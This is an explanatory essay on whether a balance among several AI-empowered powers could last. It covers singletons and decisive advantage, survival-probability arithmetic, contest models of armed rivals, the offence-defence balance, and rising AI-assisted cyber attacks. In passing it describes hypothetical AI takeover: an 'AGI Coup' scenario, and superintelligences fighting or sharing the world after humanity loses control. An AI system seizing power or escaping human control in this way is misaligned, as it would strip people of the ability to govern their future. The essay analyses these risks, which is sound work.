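# Could a balance among several AI-empowered powers last?

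## What a multipolar outcome is and what it would mean for it to last

In international relations, a multipolar system is one in which several great powers coexist and none can give orders to the rest. Europe before the First World War is the usual example. Writers on artificial intelligence use the word when they ask what would happen if AI came to do most research, production and fighting. Several states, firms or coalitions might go on holding power side by side, perhaps for centuries, or one of them might end up ruling the others. The case for a single winner starts from the possibility that AI systems will help to build better AI systems, which could turn a lead of months into one that no rival can close. Those who expect a lasting balance point to the obstacles that have so far kept anyone from conquering the world, including nuclear weapons, leaks of technology from leaders to followers,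 and the tendency of threatened states to join forces. A third possibility is that the rivals stop competing because they have made an agreement that none of them can break.

Nobody has seen a balance among several AI-empowered powers, so the evidence consists of formal models, the history of states, and judgement. Some of the disagreement arises because writers use "multipolar" and "stable" to mean quite different things.

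### Powers, singletons and decisive advantages

A *power* here is a state, firm or coalition that can defend its independence and affect the outcome for all the others. In a *multipolar outcome*, two or more powers stay independent and none can dictate to the rest. In a *unipolar outcome*, one power can impose its will on everyone else. Both definitions are about what a power is able to do, so a world where a hegemon leaves its neighbours alone out of kindness is still unipolar, because their freedom depends on its continued goodwill.

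Other writers define multipolarity differently. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a scenario multipolar if no single agent takes over the world, which leaves open how long that remains true. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) makes some durability part of the idea. It defines "polytheism" as a roughly stable equilibrium and "monotheism" as a world controlled by one AI. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people, where others count governments. The two counts can differ. If two hostile states both handed their affairs to systems that shared the same goals and worked together, there would be two governments but only one agent shaping the future.

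The word *singleton* comes from Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were near enough to interfere with it.

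The concept of a singleton is much broader than world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton, and so could a moral code. Bostrom imagines a code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have joined, and cheating is easy enough to detect, the remaining agents do better by joining. If the code spreads everywhere and prescribes enough to coordinate the whole world, it counts as the single agency, even though no one is in charge. A singleton may also contain many independent agents with clashing goals, as a liberal democracy does. Every version can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

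*Decisive strategic advantage* is also Bostrom's term, from the 2014 book. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes the definition, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A power could have such a lead and not use it. One participant in the discussion below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another instalment of the reading group, suggested that the United States may have held such an advantage just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of vast territory and most of its manufacturing, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it.

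If the first participant was right, the United States once held a decisive advantage, declined to use it, and lost it when the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. That would show that a multipolar world can survive one power gaining such an advantage. The case doesn't show this if the second was right, because the advantage never existed. A third participant added that a government facing even odds of hegemony or destruction would probably not gamble, whereas an AI that did not mind risk might. So whether a decisive advantage leads to a unipolar outcome depends partly on who holds it and how sure they are of succeeding.

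### Four meanings of stability

Someone who calls a balance stable may mean that there is no war, that every power in it survives, that there are always several powers even if the members change, or that each power's share of the world's resources stays the same.

Eighteenth-century Europe was stable throughout in the sense that a plurality of powers survived, but it was not peaceful and the distribution of power kept shifting. Its great powers fought one another in most decades. Sweden lost its Baltic provinces to Russia, Prussia seized Silesia from Austria, and Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland, one of the largest states on the continent, until nothing was left of it in 1795. Yet Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia all ended the century independent, and none dominated the others.

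Three of the meanings can be ordered from strongest to weakest. If shares stay constant, every power survives, and if every power survives, so does plurality, but neither implication holds in reverse. Peace is a separate condition. Two powers can end plurality peacefully by merging under a treaty, and repeated wars can preserve plurality by weakening whichever power has grown too strong.

A multipolar outcome needs only plurality to last, which is the least demanding standard. This makes it easier to satisfy than it sounds, but also less comforting, because several powers could remain while others are partitioned, as Poland was, or while wars continue. Governments will care about the first danger and ordinary people about the second. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several superintelligences would on the whole be safer for humanity than one, but they make an exception for long and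 inconclusive fighting among the AIs. They argue that if, say, one AI in ten shares human values, a single winner would have a ten per cent chance of sharing them, while a large population would probably include some allies. Prolonged fighting could cancel that benefit by killing humanity as a bystander.

### Three end states, and why the labels overlap

Most of the futures people describe fall into three categories. In a *lasting balance*, the powers remain independent and able to harm one another, and something keeps any of them from winning. In *dominance by one*, one power has won. In a *permanent settlement*, the powers agree on terms that fix their shares or rights and are meant never to be renegotiated.

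*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about how advanced AI might upset the military balance, calls an outcome multipolar if no nation holds a decisive strategic advantage and this remains true until at least the end of the 21st century. It illustrates the idea with four stories. In the first, the nuclear-armed states move all frontier AI development into a single complex under mutual inspection and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. In the second, they set up the same joint project after catching one state secretly seeking dominance. In the third, one state wins the AI race outright and then gives its power away, so that all humans have a roughly equal say. In the fourth, rivals stay evenly matched by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects until they sign a treaty, which AI systems then enforce, so that no nation can ever take over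 a large part of the others.

Most of these could well end in a singleton by Bostrom's definition. A jointly owned superintelligence that can put down any challenge and settle how territory is divided would be the single agency at the highest level, however many governments it answers to. The enforced treaty resembles his self-enforcing moral code. Neither label is wrong, because the post counts the parties whose wishes matter, while Bostrom counts the places where final decisions are made. But none of the four stories ends in a lasting balance as defined above, with independent rivals still able to hurt each other. Only the last passes through such a balance, on the way to its treaty.

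The difference affects how to read the post's probabilities, which are one author's judgement and not based on data. The author estimates a 2/3 chance that the leading AI project tries for a unipolar outcome and a 1/3 chance that it tries for a multipolar one. The author gives a unipolar attempt a 1/4 chance of avoiding existential catastrophe (humanity's destruction or disempowerment), because secrecy and haste leave little room for safety work. The estimate for a multipolar attempt is 3/4. Multiplying gives 2/3 × 1/4, or about 17%, for a unipolar outcome and 1/3 × 3/4, or 25%, for a multipolar one. The remaining 58% is the chance of catastrophe.

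Of those 58 points, 50 come from unipolar attempts that go wrong, so the total depends heavily on the guess that such attempts fail three times in four. The sum also leaves out attempts at one kind of outcome that end in the other, although the story of the state caught in its secret bid describes such a case. The catastrophe figure doesn't show how many powers would be left, because the author counts every world in which humanity has lost control as a catastrophe, including worlds that several rival AIs go on to share. These are the estimates of one person who has thought about the matter and who considers a multipolar outcome somewhat more likely than a unipolar one, by three to two, if catastrophe is avoided. The multipolar outcomes the author has in mind are mostly agreed settlements.

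*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report from the American research organisation RAND (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), sorts the possibilities differently. It draws on the existing literature and 26 interviews to describe eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. The scenarios were chosen for their impact and are not meant as predictions. They differ in whether several actors develop AGI in a tight race or one actor leads, and in whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops.

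With several developers, the four results are a US-led coalition of democracies, a second cold war, a "Wild Frontier" in which the United States and its adversaries all lose power, and an agreed or enforced halt. With one leading developer, they are American leadership, Chinese dominance, an "AGI Coup" that leaves both sides weaker, and a halt caused by war.

In this grid, firms in many countries can build AGI without those countries becoming equal powers. In the first scenario, firms in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build it, but the United States and its allies still pull ahead, partly by restricting access to chips. Pavel and colleagues also considered an end state in which the United States and its rivals gain in proportion, but folded it into the others because such gains tend to favour one side. The nearest scenario to a balance is "Cold War 2", in which the United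 States and China reach rough parity, a result the report calls precarious. The report describes these end states without estimating how long any of them would hold.

### Why the time scale matters

Saying that a balance would last means little without a number of years. The post's threshold is the end of this century, about 75 years away. A balance could last that long and still be a brief interval between one order and another.

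Suppose a balance has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year. Its chance of surviving *T* years is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Even a small yearly risk therefore makes collapse nearly certain over a long enough period.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically nil |
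| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

An even chance of lasting 10,000 years requires a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.007%, or one in 14,000. History cannot show that any system of states is that safe. The Cold War balance held for about 45 years, which would have been more likely than not even at a yearly risk of 1%. If Europe has gone five centuries without one power controlling it all, that is good evidence against a yearly risk much above 0.6%, because a run that long would have had only about a 5% chance at that level. But five centuries is too short to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.007% from one of 0.1%, at which a balance would almost certainly collapse within 10,000 years.

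A balance that lasts for very long must either start out extremely safe or become safer over time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how the second might happen and calls it "lock-in escape velocity". In its example, the leaders of a world government can secure their position for ten years, use that time to make themselves safe for another twenty, and use those twenty to gain forty more. Several powers could in principle do the same, but they would find it harder because what makes one of them secure may frighten the others.

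Whether a balance could last indefinitely depends on how fast its risk of collapse falls. As an invented example, suppose the future is divided into periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on, with a 10% chance of collapse in the first, or roughly 1% a year. If each later period also carries a 10% chance, the yearly risk halves from one period to the next, and the balance has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or some 10,000 years. That is far better than it would be with a constant 1% yearly risk, but the chance still shrinks towards zero as the periods go by. If the risk per period halves as well, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. In general, a balance has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the yearly risks, added up over all future time, come to a finite total.

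An obvious objection is that nothing in history has behaved like this. States, religions and empires have constantly changed, and Forethought concedes that past periods when castles or trenches gave defenders the advantage all ended. But the causes of this change might run out. Rulers die and their successors want other things, but AI systems or people with indefinite lifespans need not be replaced. New inventions overturn old arrangements, but there may be a limited number of important ones left to make. Treaties that AI systems enforce, or star systems that are far easier to hold than to seize, could remove other sources of upheaval. These are reasons to think the risk could fall, but they don't show that it would fall soon enough to save a balance through its dangerous first decades, when technology is changing fastest.

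The same essay borrows a definition that fits the problem well, from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is *locked in* at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Change can continue after lock-in in this sense. A society could be locked into a cycle of boom and bust, and a world could be locked into having several powers while borders moved and individual powers rose and fell. Other definitions are narrower. An earlier one of Riedel's, recorded in *What is lock in*, applies only to an AGI singleton whose values never change, which would rule out a locked-in balance.

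A hegemon with a 1% yearly risk of falling would be no more permanent than a balance with the same risk. Bostrom thinks that a singleton might nonetheless be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge, and he considers it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. His main support is a historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Extending that trend to a singleton is a large leap, and Bostrom notes that some technologies, such as cryptography, work against strong central control. Still, a plural system can survive the collapse of one member, since the others can take over its territory or help to rebuild it, whereas one of the two abilities that define a singleton is preventing a return to plurality.

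Nobody knows the true yearly risk that the balance will end, and this uncertainty changes the estimated chance that it lasts. If we give a 90% chance to a constant yearly risk of 1%, and a 10% chance to some mechanism that brings the risk close to zero within a few decades, the chance that the balance lasts 10,000 years is a little under 10%. Practically all of that comes from the second possibility. Over spans that long, the probability of a lasting balance is essentially the probability that such a mechanism exists and takes hold in time.

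## When rivals competing for resources can coexist

Competition itself might sustain a balance. If each extra unit of fighting effort wins less than the last, rivals eventually stop arming and go back to producing, and none gains enough to absorb the others. Economists have used models to work out when this happens. In these models, nobody enforces property rights, and everyone divides their effort between making things and taking them from others.

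The best-known model is in Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), which defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Its examples include states struggling over the globe's resources, Chicago gangs under Prohibition, gold-rush miners facing claim jumpers, and elephant seals fighting over females. Such systems can be orderly, with stable territories and regular patterns of conflict, but they can also break down in two ways. One participant may become dominant and impose a hierarchy, or the system may dissolve into what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", where nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, as with fish that feed on the move in the open sea.

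### How decisive fighting is

The model needs a rule that turns fighting effort into winnings. The usual choice is the ratio contest function,

p<sub>1</sub> = F<sub>1</sub><sup>m</sup> / (F<sub>1</sub><sup>m</sup> + F<sub>2</sub><sup>m</sup>),

where F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> are the two sides' fighting efforts and p<sub>1</sub> is the first side's share of what they are fighting over, or its chance of winning all of it. The exponent *m* is *decisiveness*, or how strongly an advantage in effort turns into a larger share. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that a high *m* corresponds to a contest with little luck in it. The value depends on military technology. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War made fighting more decisive than it had been with medieval feudal levies.

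A side with twice the other's forces takes 59% at *m* = 0.5, 67% at *m* = 1 and 89% at *m* = 3. Whether the weaker side survives depends on how this division affects later contests. Suppose the two sides are fighting over the resources they use to raise forces, and both always put the same fraction of their holdings into fighting. A side with twice the holdings then fields twice the forces, and after each contest the ratio of their holdings is the previous ratio raised to the power *m*.

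| Decisiveness | Stronger side's share after one contest | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.8% | practically 100% |

A lead shrinks with every round if decisiveness is below one, but if decisiveness is above one, the lead keeps growing until the weaker side has nothing left. This is why Hirshleifer's first condition for lasting anarchy is strongly diminishing returns to fighting effort. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts the point of collapse in Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness above one.

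Rivals can also choose how much of their resources to spend on fighting. If they spend fractions f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>, the ratio of their holdings *r* comes to rest where r = (r × f<sub>1</sub>/f<sub>2</sub>)<sup>m</sup>, which gives

r = (f<sub>1</sub>/f<sub>2</sub>)<sup>m/(1−m)</sup>.

The exponent m/(1 − m) is 1 when *m* is 0.5 and 9 when *m* is 0.9, and it grows without limit as *m* approaches one. A side that devotes a fifth more of its resources to fighting than its rival does ends up with 55% of everything at *m* = 0.5 and 84% at *m* = 0.9. A balance therefore becomes fragile well before *m* reaches one, the point at which it becomes impossible.

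Hirshleifer's second condition is that incomes stay above the minimum each contestant needs to survive. The two conditions are connected, because when fighting is more decisive, everyone arms more heavily and has less left to live on. If *n* equal rivals each arm at the level that maximises their own long-run income, taking the others' choices as given, each devotes a fraction m(n − 1)/(n − m) of its resources to arming. With two rivals, that fraction is a third at *m* = 0.5 and 82% at *m* = 0.9.

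In a world with 100 units of resources, where a power needs an income of 10 to survive, *m* = 0.5 would allow five powers to last, each with an income of about 11. A sixth would reduce every power's income to about 9. At *m* = 0.8 only two could last, and at *m* = 0.9 even two would each have an income of only about 9. The number of powers that can last therefore depends on the technology of fighting and on the income a power needs to survive. A state's needs include feeding its people, while a power run largely by AI might mostly need chips, electricity and repairs.

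The formulas describe the outcome that repeated contests would eventually settle into, but not how long a collapse would take, which could be a decade or several centuries. They also treat each contestant as a single decision-maker. Hausken instead models groups whose members share the gains from fighting but bear the burden individually. Members then hold back and let others fight, and the mix of fighting and production stays stable even when decisiveness exceeds one, though it becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. This protection may not carry over to AI-run powers, because forces made up of obedient AI systems would shirk far less.

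The richer country doesn't automatically win these contests either. In Skaperdas's simplest model, two countries produce guns and butter, and the winner takes all the butter. The more productive country gives up more butter for every gun, so it makes fewer guns. If it is four times as productive as its rival, and decisiveness is one, the poorer country makes twice as many guns and takes two-thirds of the total. Skaperdas points to the Central Asian peoples who repeatedly conquered settled empires, but warns against taking the result literally, because it fails under more general assumptions about production. The model also assumes that the more productive country is no better at making guns, but AI that improved factories would probably improve weapons too.

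### Rivals who accumulate power

In the contests above, the winnings carry over from one round to the next. *Power Consolidation in Groups*, by the economist Freddie Papazyan (2024), instead models the accumulation of power directly. Each player inherits a stock of power, some of which decays, and spends resources to rebuild or enlarge it. Building quickly takes more resources per unit of power than building slowly. The players then compete for a fixed prize, which the winner consumes, and pass their power on to successors. Power could be money for lobbying, political connections or an army. Papazyan studies inequality within societies, so applying the results to states or AI-run coalitions is an extension.

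Player *i*, who holds power x<sub>i</sub>, wins with probability

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>λx<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>λx<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>λx<sub>N</sub></sup>),

where *N* is the number of players and λ plays the part of decisiveness. Only differences in power count. Under the ratio function, having 2 units against 1 is a big advantage and having 101 against 100 is almost none, whereas here the two leads are equally good. A player with no power at all also keeps a small chance of winning, since luck always plays some role.

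The gain from a little more power is λp(1 − p). This is greatest, at 0.25λ, for a player with an even chance of winning. It drops to 0.09λ for one with a 90% or a 10% chance, and to about 0.01λ for one with a 1% chance. Players who are far behind gain so little from an extra unit of power that they stop building more, which economists call the *discouragement effect*. Closely matched players push one another to build more, without any of them getting ahead.

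A runaway leader is discouraged from building too, but with three or more players it usually still has more to gain than those behind. If the chances of winning are 50%, 25% and 25%, an extra unit is worth 0.25λ to the leader and 0.19λ to each of the others. The leader therefore builds faster, the gap widens, and eventually the others let their power decay. With only two players the incentives are always equal, because they depend on the chance of winning times the chance of losing, and 60% times 40% is the same as 40% times 60%. One of two players can then win out permanently only if having power makes it easier to get more. For two states racing to develop AI, that would mean better AI makes further improvements easier.

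Papazyan proves that only three kinds of distribution of power are stable, meaning that the players return to them after a small disturbance. Power may be equal, with everyone at the maximum or, in a trivial case, everyone at zero. It may be oligarchic, with several players at the maximum and the rest at zero. Or one dictator may hold power alone. Several of these can be stable at once, in which case the outcome depends on where the players start. In a three-player simulation, players who start close together race one another up to equal power. If two start well ahead of the third, they form an oligarchy, and if one starts far enough ahead, it becomes dictator.

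Equality is harder to sustain among more players because each faces more combined competition and so gains less from keeping up. When *N* players are equal, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and an extra unit of power is worth λ(N − 1)/N<sup>2</sup> to each. Equality is stable only if this value exceeds the marginal cost of maintaining full power. If λ is 4 and that cost is 0.5, the last unit is worth 1.0 to each of two players, 0.56 to each of six and 0.49 to each of seven, so equality holds among six players but fails among seven.

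In large groups, only dictatorships and small enough oligarchies remain stable, provided the maximum level of power is high enough. Papazyan presents this as an explanation of the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that a few people end up running every large organisation. Dictators survive in large groups because each of the many powerless players has a small chance of winning, and together they give the dictator a reason to stay strong.

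Applied to world politics, this model is more encouraging for plurality than it sounds. An oligarchy of four is disastrous for the rest of a society, but a world with four independent powers is still multipolar. The model suggests that twenty contenders might shrink to a handful, and that the handful could last if they were closely matched. It does not support the same conclusion if one power starts far ahead.

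### Where the two models disagree

Hirshleifer and Papazyan reach nearly opposite conclusions about decisive contests. Hirshleifer concludes that high decisiveness destroys the balance. In Papazyan's model, greater decisiveness (a higher λ) allows equality to survive among more players, because players lose so much by falling slightly behind that everyone keeps up. But this holds only if the players are already close to equal; otherwise, a higher λ speeds up the concentration of power.

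The disagreement comes from what winners do with their winnings. Hirshleifer's contestants gain resources they can use in the next fight. Papazyan's winners consume the prize and start the next round no stronger, while the losers keep all their power. In *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, a later version of the paper, Papazyan (2025) notes that unequal outcomes would be more likely if winners gained power and losers lost it. A version in which players can also invest in productive capital is still in preparation.

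For AI-empowered powers, Hirshleifer's assumption is more realistic when the prize is territory, energy or chip factories, which can all support further growth. Papazyan's assumption suits contests over things that get used up, such as a year's export revenue. A balance would be much safer if powers mostly competed over income and rarely took one another's productive base.

### Which assumptions AI-run powers would break

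Papazyan's players live for one period and care only about that period's prize. The results still hold if players look ahead but are fairly impatient. If they are very patient, the discouragement effect that creates dictators disappears, and full equality becomes the only stable distribution. Reaching maximum power takes a limited time while the benefits last forever, so a player who cares enough about the future will always make the effort to catch up. This could be the most relevant case for AI systems or people with indefinite lifespans, though Papazyan treats it as a technicality.

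But the argument holds only if losers survive and there is a maximum for them to reach. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that patience can lead to war when fighting changes the rivals' positions for a long time afterwards. A power that expects to exist for a thousand years might accept a terrible war now to gain centuries without a competitor. Patience therefore makes a balance more likely to last if defeated powers can rebuild, but less likely if one victory can be final.

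The assumption about costs may also fail. In Papazyan's model, rapid building has to be expensive, or a leader could get too far ahead to catch before rivals responded. Copying a trained AI system is quick and cheap, which weakens this constraint. Chips, power stations and factories still take time to build, and hurrying them raises the price, so the constraint would hold only as long as physical equipment remained the main limit on growth.

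Both models also assume fixed technology, so decisiveness, the cost of arms and the rate at which power decays never change. AI could alter all three within a few years. A new weapon could raise *m* from 0.8 to 1.2 and turn a self-correcting balance into a self-destroying one, even if no one had gained or lost territory beforehand. Papazyan notes that such changes would shift the boundaries between the starting points that lead to equality, oligarchy and dictatorship.

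Leaving out bargaining matters less than one might expect, because rivals who can bargain still have reason to arm. Skaperdas points out that war is destructive and its outcome uncertain, so both sides usually do better by dividing the prize according to their chances of winning. But they still need arms to secure a good share. Papazyan finds that adding a stage in which players can agree to split the prize changes none of the results. An agreement to limit the arms themselves could change them, but neither model allows for one.

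The models also leave out alliances of the weak against the strong. In the usual contest functions, the outcome between two parties depends only on their own arms. Papazyan leaves coalitions to future work and suggests that they might counteract the concentration of power. Since threatened states often seek allies, this omission probably makes the models too pessimistic about whether several powers can survive.

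### What competition does to the survivors' values

Several powers might last for centuries and still end up with very different goals from those they started with. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a future population of digital minds that can copy themselves. Minds that spend everything on work and reproduction multiply faster than those that also spend time on art, play or friendship. Those activities could eventually vanish, and consciousness might too if unconscious processes do the same work using fewer resources. Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could reliably prevent this. If so, the members of a lasting balance might stay independent but lose most of what made them worth preserving.

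Values can change by imitation as well as by replacement. *War or peace?*, a dynamical analysis of anarchy, models individuals who learn from repeated encounters how to treat one another. They can settle into peace or war depending on where they start, but even a small percentage of aggressors can gradually make everyone else aggressive. Konrad and Morath (2015) study which preferences about fighting would survive an evolutionary process among a small set of players, such as neighbouring countries. They find that players with those preferences reject some peaceful divisions that ordinary self-interested players would accept. One reason to expect this is that a player in a small group can get ahead by damaging its rivals as well as by enriching itself.

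The main reply is that a secure power can resist, because it needs only enough strength to make an attack unprofitable and doesn't have to match its most ruthless rival in every respect. How much freedom this leaves depends on decisiveness, *m*. Under the formula above for long-run shares, a power that puts 10% less of its resources into fighting than an otherwise identical rival keeps 47% of the total at *m* = 0.5, so it loses little by having other interests. At *m* = 0.9 it keeps only 28%, and above one it loses everything.

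Slower growth can erode even a secure position. If two powers start with economies of equal size, and one grows by 5% a year while the other spends more on consumption and grows by 4.5%, the first economy will be about 2.6 times as large as the second after 200 years. The gap stops widening once the powers have claimed all the available resources, so a power that restrains its growth loses the most ground during the race for unclaimed resources and much less afterwards.

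Natural selection may also be a poor model for a handful of long-lived powers. Selection needs many competitors, with frequent births and deaths, so it would have little effect on five powers that never die or divide. And if an AI system can copy its goals exactly, they need not drift as the goals of human institutions do. Inside each power, however, millions of AI systems, firms and agencies might compete for budgets and influence. Even if a government were safe from its neighbours, the parts of it best at winning resources could gradually take over the rest.

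## Whether AI favours attack or defence

In Hirshleifer's and Papazyan's contests, a unit of fighting effort counts the same whoever uses it, but in real wars it matters who is attacking. Soldiers behind cover are harder to kill than soldiers advancing on them, and by an old rule of thumb an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through. If AI raised that ratio to ten, small powers could hold out against much larger ones for as long as the advantage lasted. If AI pushed it below one, either of two equally sized powers could conquer the other, and whichever struck first would probably survive.

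### What the balance measures

Political scientists call this the offence-defence balance. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a common measure from Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces defending it. A state that must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour's $1 million army faces a ratio of three to one. Robert Jervis, who wrote what Garfinkel and Dafoe call the foundational article on the subject, also asked how much a state gains by moving first. That gain can be large even when the cost ratio favours defence. For example, a missile force might be expensive to match but easy to destroy by surprise, in which case each side feels safe only if it fires before the other.

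Writers have since stretched the phrase to cover the damage attacks do, the coercion they make possible and the inconvenience they cause. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews these meanings and casts doubt on whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours. Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) asks the more basic question of whether technology, geography and human factors create a meaningful balance that substantially affects how likely and severe wars are.

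One number probably can't describe the balance between attack and defence for a whole era. Napoleon took Berlin 19 days after invading Prussia in 1806, because the roads were good and his troops could live off rich farmland. In 1812 he invaded Russia with much the same weapons and the largest army Europe had yet seen, and lost most of it to distance, hunger, disease and cold. But a world of several powers can end only if one of them can conquer or destroy the others, so the balance that matters here is the one for that task, between particular powers.

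### Why a middling advantage to attack is the worst

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that most scholars have been only partly right to assume that the easier it is to attack, the worse off states will be. In their model, two identical states repeatedly choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. If neither attacks, they split the issues they disagree about and the game continues. If either attacks, they fight until one wins. The winner takes everything and never needs to arm again, while the loser gets nothing from then on.

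An attacker with arms A defeats a defender with arms D with probability

p = bA / (bA + D),

where *b* measures how far conditions favour attack. At *b* = 1/3 an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance, and at *b* = 3 the defender needs three times the attacker's. Technology, geography, tactics and morale all go into *b*.

In an invented case, each state has one unit of resources per period and values the next period at 60% of the present one. The disputed issues are worth 0.4 per period, the rival's territory is worth 0.5, and the winner of a war loses 0.1. Solving the model for different values of *b* gives the following results.

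| Attack advantage *b* | Outcome | Resources spent on arms | Average welfare, compared with unarmed peace | Powers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Peace | 1% | 99% | 2 |
| 0.5 | Peace | 7% | 94% | 2 |
| 0.8 | Peace | 27% | 78% | 2 |
| 1 | War | 75% | 58% | 1 |
| 10 | War | 25% | 75% | 1 |
| 100 | War | 3% | 82% | 1 |

As long as peace holds, a rise in *b*, the advantage of attack over defence, makes states worse off because they must spend more on arms to deter each other. When *b* is above 0.8, no level of arms is enough to deter an attack, and states fight. Welfare is lowest when neither attack nor defence has the advantage, because extra arms then affect the outcome most. If two states have equal forces, a 10% increase in one side's arms raises its chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points at *b* = 1 but only 0.8 points at *b* = 10, where attacking matters far more than having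 the bigger army. States at war therefore put a smaller share of their resources into arms when attack is very strong.

Such wars are also shorter. Bressler and colleagues add a version in which war is a series of operations, each with a 1/(b + 1) chance of ending in stalemate. The expected number of operations is (b + 1)/b, which is 11 at *b* = 0.1, two at *b* = 1 and 1.1 at *b* = 10. The table holds the cost of war fixed, so it leaves out the saving from shorter wars.

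The last column is more relevant than the welfare column to whether a balance lasts. Moving from *b* = 0.8 to *b* = 100 raises average welfare from 78% to 82%, but only because the average includes a winner that has escaped the arms race for good, now that the other state is gone. Bressler and colleagues point to China's Warring States, whose fortifications were nearly impregnable for much of the period. Siege engines and large permanent armies then made conquest feasible, and between 230 and 221 BC the state of Qin conquered all its rivals. Bressler and colleagues count this as an improvement for the Chinese people, but it also ended a balance that had lasted over two centuries.

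Survival is thus much simpler than welfare in this model. Both states last if *b* is low enough for deterrence to work, and otherwise one disappears. The more patient the states are, the lower *b* must be, because patience makes a final victory more tempting. If the two states in the example valued the next period at 90% of the present one, peace would fail once *b* passed about 0.38, so they would be safe only if an attacker needed more than 2.7 times the defender's arms for even odds. Rulers or AI systems that expect to be around for centuries would need a stronger defensive advantage than today's governments do.

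The model has only two states, so no third state can help the victim. It also assumes that both states know the true value of *b*, but real leaders have often thought attack easier than it was. In 1914 France and Germany both launched offensives expecting quick success, and ended up in trench warfare. An error like that leads to a war that an accurate estimate should have deterred, though the attacker won't necessarily win.

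### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio of forces an attacker needs, such as three to one, can change simply because both sides have more weapons. In their model of an invasion, the defender spreads its forces evenly along a front because it doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. Only so many troops can fight effectively at each point. Suppose there are ten points, each with room for one unit of force, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If both sides have one unit, 0.8 units get through. That amount rises to 1.2 when each side has two or three units, then falls to 0.8 with four and zero with five.

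Growth in both armies first helps the attacker, who exploits gaps in the line, and then the defender, who fills them. The same thing happens in their model of *zero days*, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system contains *N* flaws, and the attacker and defender independently find *A* and *D* of them, the attacker can expect to be left with

A × (N − D) / N

that it can use. Out of 1,000 flaws, if each side finds 100, the attacker has 90 usable ones. If each finds 500 it has 250, if each finds 900 it is back to 90, and if each finds them all it has none.

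This matters for AI because software can be copied and run in large numbers, so effort on both sides could grow a thousandfold. But the pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this if it relies on interceptor missiles. If each interceptor has a chance *P* of hitting and the ship fires *k* of them at each incoming missile, a fraction (1 − P)<sup>k</sup> of the incoming missiles will get through. With *P* at 80% and two interceptors per missile, 4% get through, which is an average of 0.4 missiles out of ten and four out of a hundred. Doubling both arsenals therefore doubles the number that get through, and the defender can't keep adding interceptors, because they would start to get in one another's way.

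### Cyber operations

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency also said none of the weaknesses they were exploiting was new.

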